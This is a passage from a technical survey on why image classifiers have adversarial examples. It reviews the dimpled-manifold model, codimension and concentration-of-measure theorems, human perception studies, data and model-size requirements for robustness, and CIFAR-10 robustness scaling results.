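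The model accounts for several known facts. The perturbations look like noise because they are perpendicular to the directions in which real images differ. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which is harder to learn and lowers accuracy. Deeper dimples also make the gradient point more along the manifold, which could explain why the gradients of robust networks follow the outlines of objects.

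Much of this account explains facts that were already known. The 2021 version made three testable claims: that natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, that decision boundaries pass close to the manifold, and that the gradient is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues called the first claim essentially common knowledge and the second equivalent to the known fact that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby. Their main experiments therefore tested the third.

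#### Which way do the perturbations point?

They began with artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated inputs of 3,072 values from 128 underlying numbers, trained a network to separate two classes, and took one step of PGD. A step in a random direction would be about 4.9 times as long as its component along the manifold. On two curved manifolds, the actual steps were 32.8 and 18.1 times as long. This is the strongest evidence for the model, although they left the experiment out of a revised version of the paper.

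On a flat manifold the ratio was 1.0, so the step stayed within the data's subspace. Shamir and colleagues expected this because a flat boundary already separates the classes there, so dimples bring no advantage. The result is more surprising given the 2023 theorem, which guarantees some slope outside a flat subspace. Both can be true because the theorem doesn't limit the slope inside the subspace, where it may be far larger. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, while the experiment used Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately.

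For natural images nobody knows the manifold, so they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. Shamir and colleagues measured how far PGD had to move an image to change the answer when it could go in any direction, only along the approximate manifold, or only perpendicular to it:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
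| Input dimensions n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold dimensions k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance in any direction | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Distance along the manifold | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Distance off the manifold | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |

The perturbations along the manifold also made visual sense. To turn an aeroplane into a bird, for example, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings.

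Chance alone would produce most of the gap between these distances, so they are weaker support than they appear. If the network's steepest direction were unrelated to the manifold, only about √(k/n) of its length would lie along the manifold, and an attack confined there would have to go about √(n/k) times as far. That ratio is 7.0 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet, while the measured ratios are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations point away from the manifold more than a random direction would, and the difference is small.

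Shamir and colleagues reported the same pattern when they compared the length of each perturbation with its component along the manifold. They suggested that MNIST fell short because even a linear classifier can handle it. They put more weight on their finding that the component along the manifold produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the class scores. But in a linear classifier whose steepest direction is random, the expected share is k/n, or 2%, 4% and 2%.

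The approximate manifold may also be too crude for this purpose. The reported average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction is 7.88, although the quoted mean squared error implies about 0.55. Both figures exceed the 0.30 needed to change the network's answer.

The evidence for the two phases is also suggestive. In networks with two or three inputs, the boundary visibly moved towards the data and then formed dimples. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. That fits the model, but the average distance doesn't reveal the boundary's shape.

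#### Mislabelled images, and a critic

The model also offers an explanation for how a network trained only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels can learn to classify ordinary images. Suppose real images of cats and guacamole lie at height 0, and the first network's boundary passes at height −ε beneath the cats and +ε above the guacamole. An attack moves each cat down to −2ε, where the network classifies it as guacamole. A second network trains on these images with the label "guacamole", so its boundary has to pass above them. If its dimples also have depth ε, the boundary is at −ε, the same height as the first network's. An ordinary cat at height 0 is above this boundary, so the second network classifies it as a cat.

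The geometry works as long as the second network's dimples are less than 2ε deep. But Shamir and colleagues fitted the explanation to a 2019 result and didn't test a new prediction from it.

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine-learning papers, disagreed with the model in a June 2021 video. According to the description on Let's Play Index, a catalogue of online videos, he wrote replication code and discussed a rival "Stretchy Feature Model". The revised paper doesn't mention the video. The model also doesn't explain transfer, a larger gap that both versions acknowledge. Shamir and colleagues hoped that the common shape of the manifold would help explain it. But a CIFAR-10 image has about 2,900 directions perpendicular to a 128-dimensional manifold, and the model doesn't explain why separately trained networks should form their dimples along the same few.

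### Adversarial examples on the manifold

By 2018, many researchers believed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and some had built defences that project inputs back onto an estimate of that manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this view in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. When they projected adversarial examples onto the nearest valid letter image, they almost always recovered the original image, which meant that the perturbations were almost perpendicular to the manifold.

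A random perturbation would also look almost perpendicular to the surface, because the projection could adjust only six numbers, for position, shear, scale and rotation, in images of 784 pixels. Only about 9% of a random perturbation's length would lie along a six-dimensional surface in that space.

They also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. Their attack changed the numbers from which a generator produces the image, rather than the pixels directly, and limited how much each number could change. The result counts as adversarial if the network misclassifies it while the true label is still the most probable one. Such examples exist, though they were significantly harder to find. They look like real variations, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. They usually change the pixels by more than ordinary adversarial examples do, so many would exceed the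 small limits on pixel changes that researchers normally use.

The most informative experiment varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 for the same network. With more images, test error and the success rate of attacks along the manifold both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues concluded that failures on the manifold are generalisation errors, like mistakes on new test images. Ordinary adversarial examples must have some other cause, or at least one that more data of the same kind doesn't remove. This supports the off-manifold view better than the measured angles do, because it shows that changing the amount of data affects one kind of failure much more than the other. However, the images were small and simple. The pattern also held on a set of face photographs, but most of the on-manifold examples there weren't very realistic.

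### Is the gap in dimension the cause?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attributed much of the problem to codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number of dimensions of the data manifold. To be robust, a classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. That region has as many dimensions as the input space, even though the manifold itself has fewer.

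Adversarial training works on balls of radius ε around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the codimension is high, these balls fill very little of the tube, the set of all points within ε of the data manifold. For a flat 10-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, their bound implies that the balls fill less than four trillionths of the tube's volume, even if the training points form a grid so dense that every point of the manifold is within ε of one. This result matters most for a method that behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks generalise better than that, since adversarially trained ones resist attacks on many test images.

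High codimension doesn't necessarily make a classifier fragile, either. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. With enough training points, its boundary stays far from the manifold however many unused dimensions there are. In the two-dimensional example, it would be close to the upright line x = 0. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell constructed a k-dimensional manifold for which guaranteeing robustness with balls around the training points takes at least 2^(k/2) times as many points as a nearest-neighbour classifier needs.

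Adversarial examples can also occur when few directions lead off the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on an artificial dataset of two concentric 499-dimensional spheres in 500-dimensional space. Only one direction at each point leads off the sphere, yet they found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell objected that the training points covered the spheres too thinly, and noted that with careful sampling the network classifies the manifold perfectly but still has adversarial examples off it.

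So a large codimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. The evidence still allows a weaker claim, that because images vary in relatively few directions, a network can classify them accurately while its boundary runs very close to them. Something else has to bring the boundary that close. Candidates include overfitting, leftover random weights and the ease of learning shallow dimples in the boundary, but none of them yet explains why separately trained networks are vulnerable in so many of the same directions.

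## High dimension as an unavoidable cause

The explanations so far attribute adversarial examples to how people build or train networks. In 2018 several groups argued that high dimension alone can make them unavoidable. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point may lie near the edge of any region that isn't very small, a property mathematicians call concentration of measure. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, nearly all the other inputs should then lie close to an error, whatever the classifier's design.

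### Why the edge is so close

If one hemisphere of a sphere of radius 1 is painted red, 52.5% of the surface in three dimensions is either red or within 0.05 of the red region. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the share is at least 98.7%. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest border, shows that the share is at least as large for a red region of any other shape that covers half the surface.

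Random noise behaves in a similar way. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a correctly classified image. The noise has a Euclidean length of about σ√3072, or 55σ. Suppose also that the decision boundary is flat and that 0.1% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. Such a number exceeds 3.1σ 0.1% of the time, so the boundary must be 3.1σ away. In general,

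d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where d is the distance to the boundary, μ is the error rate in noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The nearest error is therefore about 18 times closer than a typical noisy copy, although 99.9% of those copies cause no error.

For boundaries of other shapes, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 3.1σ of an error. The clean image may be much further away. For example, a classifier that fails only when the noise is longer than 57.6σ also has an error rate of 0.1%. A typical noisy copy is 2.2σ from an error, but the clean image is 57.6σ from one.

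### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues worked out the argument for the two concentric spheres described in the previous section. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which one a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when the researchers ran PGD along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

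They proved that for any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

In 500 dimensions, this gives a distance of 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. The networks were therefore about as robust on this dataset as any classifier with the same error rate could be, but this doesn't explain why they made any errors.

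The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One of the architectures had an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, and with unlimited data it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training points it still had errors, but none appeared in 20 million tests, even though the ellipsoid had the wrong width along more than half of its 500 axes. For a typical point, the effects of these wrong widths cancelled out.

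They also started this network with a perfect decision boundary and continued training it. Adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss, which can fall even as the worst-case loss rises. High dimension explains why rare errors lie close to almost every input, but in this experiment training introduced the errors.

### Theorems for other kinds of data

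Three other papers from 2018 proved comparable results for wider classes of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) considered images spread over the cube of all possible pixel values. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumed that a generator turns d random Gaussian numbers into an image, and that small changes to those numbers change the image only a little. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covered every distribution that has the concentration property.

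| | Assumption about the data | What counts as adversarial | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | No class has a density above U, where U = 1 means an even spread over the cube | The classifier gives a nearby input a different answer | At least 1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of a class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator makes the images, changing them by at most L per unit change in its input | The classifier gives a nearby input a different answer | With two or more classes of at most half the data each, over 80% of images have one within 2L; a typical image has length about √d |
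| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The distribution is concentrated | The classifier is wrong about a nearby input | For common distributions, changes of order √n suffice where inputs have size of order n |

The second column of the table shows where the theorems are most open to challenge, and the third also matters. If images filled the cube evenly, a small change to an image would often change its true class, so a perfect classifier would have to change its output too. The first two theorems would count that as an adversarial example, but the usual definition would not.

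Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is strong when images are spread evenly (U = 1). With the usual L2 budget of 0.5, at least 93% of a class is misclassified or has an adversarial example, in any number of dimensions. The L∞ version is much weaker. For example, suppose a classifier only checks whether one pixel value is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can flip the output only when that pixel value is already within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of evenly spread images.

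Fawzi and colleagues also addressed transfer, proving that two accurate classifiers must share adversarial perturbations because the classifiers divide up the generated images in nearly the same way. The theorem shows that some perturbation fools both, but not that a perturbation computed for one will fool the other, which is what researchers observe.

### Errors in noise and errors under attack

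Real networks misclassify some noisy images, so researchers can test the half-space formula's prediction without knowing how natural images are distributed. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. The formula predicts that the nearest error is 2.3σ from the image.

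Most images fell near the predicted line, whether the network had ordinary training, training on noisy images or adversarial training. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong label found a different one at only 0.024.

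They also measured the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error. For a given error rate, the isoperimetric inequality limits this distance whatever the shape of the boundary, and all five networks were close to the limit. Under this limit, a typical noisy image at σ = 0.1 can be 0.5 from the nearest error only if the error rate in that noise is below about three in ten million. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 77.5% of noisy test images.

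The relation can also help identify weak defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise. A simple noise test would have raised suspicion about them before anyone designed a stronger attack.

The relation is limited as an explanation, though, because for a flat boundary the error rate in noise and the distance to the boundary measure the same thing, so neither causes the other. The experiments are good evidence that boundaries are roughly flat at this scale and that adversarial examples don't require strange pockets, but they leave open why the boundary is so close. The relation also doesn't always hold. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attributed to a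 boundary that isn't close to flat.

### Are natural images spread out enough?

The assumption of an even spread fails badly for photographs. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could vary independently, but only over 99% of its range. U would then be about 26 trillion, and Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would guarantee nothing for perturbations shorter than about 2.1, four times the usual budget. If each value kept to half its range, the required length would be 18.4, equivalent to changing every value by a third of the full range. Real images are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels are similar. If they lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite.

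Shafahi and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested a partial fix, adding a little noise to the images so that they fill some volume. The theorem then applies to the noisy images, but U may still be enormous.

They also proved that higher dimension alone doesn't make greater vulnerability unavoidable. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had done with CIFAR-10 images. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at some L2 distance, every classifier of digits twice as wide is vulnerable at exactly twice that distance. The enlarged images also have twice the L2 norm, so the distance relative to the norm is unchanged. Ordinary networks again became more vulnerable as the images grew, but the theorem shows that this was a failure of training. Dimension also can't explain why CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable than networks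 for 56 × 56 digits, with or without adversarial training, because the digit images have slightly more values.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that a network assigns to that class, so most of those inputs could lie near the edge of the region while all the natural images lie far from it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on the surface of a 100-dimensional sphere, where a robust classifier becomes possible once each class occupies a small enough part of the surface.

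The most direct test measures how concentrated real datasets are. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for the least harmful set of errors a classifier could make. The set has to contain at least a given share of the images, and as few other images as possible should lie within ε of it. For L∞ perturbations, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then compared the result with robust classifiers of similar accuracy:

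| Dataset and budget | Error set: clean → under attack | Trained classifier: clean → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration therefore leaves at least 24 percentage points of the robust network's errors unexplained. The gap is larger for ordinary networks, which can fail on every image at this budget. With an L2 budget of 0.49, the errors grew only from 5.14% to 5.83%, so concentration explains almost none of the vulnerability at that budget. A better search could find an error set that grows even less, which would widen these gaps.

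The search shows only that such an error set exists, and Mahloujifar and colleagues cautioned that learning a classifier with those errors might be very hard or infeasible. Later models have still closed much of the gap. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench now fails on 24.72% of images under attack. This is below the 29.21% in the table, but that figure applies to classifiers with a clean error rate of about 14%. For a clean error rate of about 6%, the 2019 search found a set that grows to only 18.13%.

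Other measurements gave similar results. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set for MNIST that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with 0.7% errors, the average distance was 1.3. Using a generator of CIFAR-10-like images, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that, for any classifier, a quarter of images have adversarial examples within 1/10 of the image's length. For the same fraction of images, an adversarially trained network failed within 1/500 of the length and an ordinary one within 1/5,000.

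The theorems show that errors and vulnerability are linked when data are spread out enough, and that robustness has some limit on every dataset. But natural images are too tightly packed for that limit to explain the tiny perturbations that fool ordinary networks.

### Are people vulnerable too?

A theorem that holds for every classifier would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that if people resist small perturbations, then no smooth, high-dimensional generator can correctly model natural images. It therefore matters whether small perturbations can fool people. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain to find such perturbations, so researchers make them for networks and test whether they change people's judgments.

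In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a series of high-contrast patterns. Participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The team designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels, which is four times the usual limit and enough for people to notice.

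People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, a control that barely affected networks. The increase was moderate. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which apparently reports the same data, puts it at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, people chose between two incorrect labels, and the perturbation could change pixel values by up to 40 levels. They chose the label it was aimed at more often than chance.

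Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment with 389 people, the photograph showed neither of the two target classes, and each version was perturbed toward a different one. At 2 levels, people chose the version perturbed toward the class they were asked about 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Across all perturbation sizes, the average human bias in this experiment was 5 to 7 points.

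These effects on a forced choice are small but reliable, and they don't mean that people misread the images. Participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on other kinds of adversarial image was weak and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and labels.

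People also classify most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an accurate visual system can resist perturbations that defeat networks. People could still have small adversarial examples of their own that cannot be found using any network. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether people with unlimited time have such examples. The slight bias that people share with networks does not support the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable either, because the theorems give no reason why a perturbation computed for a network should push a person towards the same wrong answer.

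## Too little data and too few parameters

Human vision suggests that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust, but training may fail to find one because the training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that in a simple model of data, robustness requires far more training examples than ordinary accuracy does.

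Their motivating example was a network they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it had learned to classify new images but not to classify them robustly.

### Why robustness can take more examples

In the model, each input has d values, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is

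x = yθ + noise

where θ is the average positive example, with values of typical size 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every value. The learner doesn't know θ.

Suppose d = 3,072 and σ = 4. The noise in each value is four times the signal, but a classifier can add up weak evidence from all 3,072 values. A learner with a single labelled example can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new positive example, the score w·x is about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 910. The classifier therefore misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand new examples.

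An L∞ attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, with an average size of about 3.3. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can lower the score by about 5,050, which reverses nearly every answer. A learner who knew θ would use weights of size 1, and the same attack would lower the score by only 1,536. So a robust classifier exists, but one example isn't enough to find it.

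Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. With 16 examples, the attack lowers the score by about 1,800, and the classifier is almost always right again. In general, n has to grow in proportion to ε²σ². In the theorem, σ can grow as d^(1/4), which is the most noise at which one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Robustness then takes about ε²√d examples.

No other algorithm can do much better. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples are scattered around z and new negative ones around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then centred on zero, and no classifier can do better than chance. This attack works until n reaches about ε²√d / log d.

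Schmidt and colleagues point out that their model reproduces transfer, because the same perturbation defeats every learner trained on the same examples. The model reproduces transfer much less well when learners have separate training data. If two learners each have one example of their own, the attack that lowers the first learner's score by 5,050 lowers the second's by only about 300. Real networks trained on separate images share far more of their weaknesses than these two learners do.

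The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every value is +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example. MNIST digits are also close to binary, and adding a similar thresholding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed to be robust. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Both results fit the theory, which predicts that thresholding helps only when the data is nearly binary.

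### Adding real and generated images

The obvious test was to add to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved that in the Gaussian model the extra examples don't need labels. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples can guess the labels of the rest. Its wrong guesses weaken the signal in the average, but adding examples still reduces the noise.

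They then took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, had an ordinary network label them, and adversarially trained a second network on everything. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with 55.4% for the leading method without the extra images. AutoAttack later reduced the 62.5% to 59.53%. On SVHN, a large set of house-number photographs, using the true labels instead of guesses added at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise found that unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement of labelled ones.

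Later groups generated the extra images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, and trained it only on CIFAR-10 itself. With a million generated images and some improvements to training, they reached 64.20%. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used still more images and a larger network. RobustBench gives these figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

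| Model | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

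The last model was still in first place in April 2026. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the best model, but that is the AutoAttack score of a modified version of the same network, and an attack adapted to the modification lowered the score to 73.10%. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Wang and colleagues' 2023 model was still first, at 42.66%.

The table overstates the effect of data because the networks also grew and the training methods improved. By 2020 the best model without extra images had reached 57.14%, 13 points above Mądry and colleagues' model.

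Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the network and the length of training fixed and changing only the number of generated images. Robust accuracy was 54.37% with none, 58.85% with 100,000 and 62.76% with 500,000. Increasing the number to 50 million added less than two points more, which they attributed to the network's limited capacity. The extra images also nearly eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. It fell 9 points from its peak without generated images, but hardly at all with 500,000 or more.

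### Do the gains confirm the explanation?

Schmidt and colleagues predicted before these experiments that more data would help, and it did. The prediction wasn't very risky, though, because nearly any account of learning would lead people to expect the same. The distinctive part of their theorem is the √d factor, which these experiments didn't test because they varied the number of images, not their dimension.

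Ordinary training is a harder test of the data explanation. In the Gaussian model, averaging enough examples produces a robust classifier, so the learner doesn't need adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues also trained a network in the ordinary way on their enlarged dataset, which was eleven times the size of the original. The network reached 96.4% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. The extra data improved robustness only when the network was trained for robustness. Stutz and colleagues had seen much the same on small images.

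The generated images are also a problem for the theory. A diffusion model's only information about the classes comes from the 50,000 images it was trained on and the assumptions built into its design. The lower bound covers every procedure that starts from the same examples, including one that trains a generator. So the rise from 57% to 74% shows that the original 50,000 images were enough for much more robustness than earlier methods had achieved. Schmidt and colleagues allowed for something like this, noting that an algorithm with suitable prior knowledge could succeed with fewer examples than their bound requires.

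It isn't clear what the generated images contribute. Wang and colleagues found that quality matters, since training with a million poor images gave 57.78% robust accuracy and a million good ones gave 63.35%. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suspect that quality may not be the most important factor. When they trained a network on only the original images, making its internal representations resemble those of a diffusion model raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%.

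Adversarially trained networks are more robust on training images than on new ones. This gap prompted the theory, which is most convincing as an explanation of it. The theory is a poor explanation of why ordinary networks are so fragile.

### Too few parameters

A network may also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting n noisy examples in d dimensions smoothly takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit them at all. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

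- The model's output depends smoothly on its p parameters, none of which is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function is close to its average on nearly all of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere qualify, as do mixtures of such data.
- The labels are partly random, so even the best predictor has an average squared error of σ² > 0.

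Suppose a model fits the training data better than the noise should allow, with an average squared error at least κ below σ². Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ (κ/σ) · √(nd/p)

Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the most the output can change per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, √(nd/p) is about 55 with 50,000 parameters and falls to 1 with 154 million.

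The proof begins with a single function whose slope is at most L. By isoperimetry, it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The rarer of the two values has probability at most about e^(−d/L²), so the chance that the function matches n random labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound. About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit, because a model can store the position and label of every training example and place a smooth bump at each.

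Bubeck and Sellke estimated how many parameters a robust network would need on real data, though they called these estimates highly speculative. They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension, closer to that of the data manifold. For MNIST this gave 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

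The theorem has a serious gap as an explanation of adversarial examples, because it guarantees that a small model is steep somewhere, but not near typical images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, yet ordinary networks have adversarial examples near almost every image. The theorem also doesn't show that a large network will be smooth, and it doesn't apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise.

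*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxed the theorem's assumptions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extended it to other kinds of data and to models with several outputs. The 2026 paper also states the constants, which include a factor of 1/512. Even for a CIFAR-10 network with only 50,000 parameters, the guaranteed minimum slope would be at most about 0.1 for inputs of length 1. Any classifier whose output runs from −1 to +1 over such inputs is already steeper than that. The law therefore shows how the required size scales with n and d, but it doesn't give a usable minimum for a particular network.

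### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and larger networks could go. They adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Lower image quality raises B and E.

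The fitted formula was useful at practical scales because it indicated that Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million then reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation, about one percentage point above the old record.

Under the forecast, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% at larger scales, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The study's best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

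To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the original label. By that rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

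People see a relevant change in these 727 images, so the images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. An attack on a robust network has to alter what the picture seems to show, even though a budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small for that. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three raters, all from the research team, and the prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude in computation. Invalid images also can't explain the gap between 74% and 90%, which comes from images that the network misclassifies although people still recognise the original class.

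No later work has reached or revised the predicted ceiling of 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the figure. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also found that, for one kind of network with provable robustness, extra data eventually stopped helping much unless the network grew too. In 2026, Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, trained with 50 million generated images, had a robust accuracy of 72.03%. The slow progress since 2024 fits the forecast, but no model has come close enough to 90% to show whether the ceiling is real.

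## The non-robust features account

Carmon and colleagues' network still had zero robust accuracy after ordinary training on eleven times the usual number of images. One possible reason is that the patterns an attacker can reverse are also good predictors of the label, so using them lowers the training loss however many images there are. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset in which any highly accurate classifier has to rely on such patterns.

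### One strong feature and many weak ones

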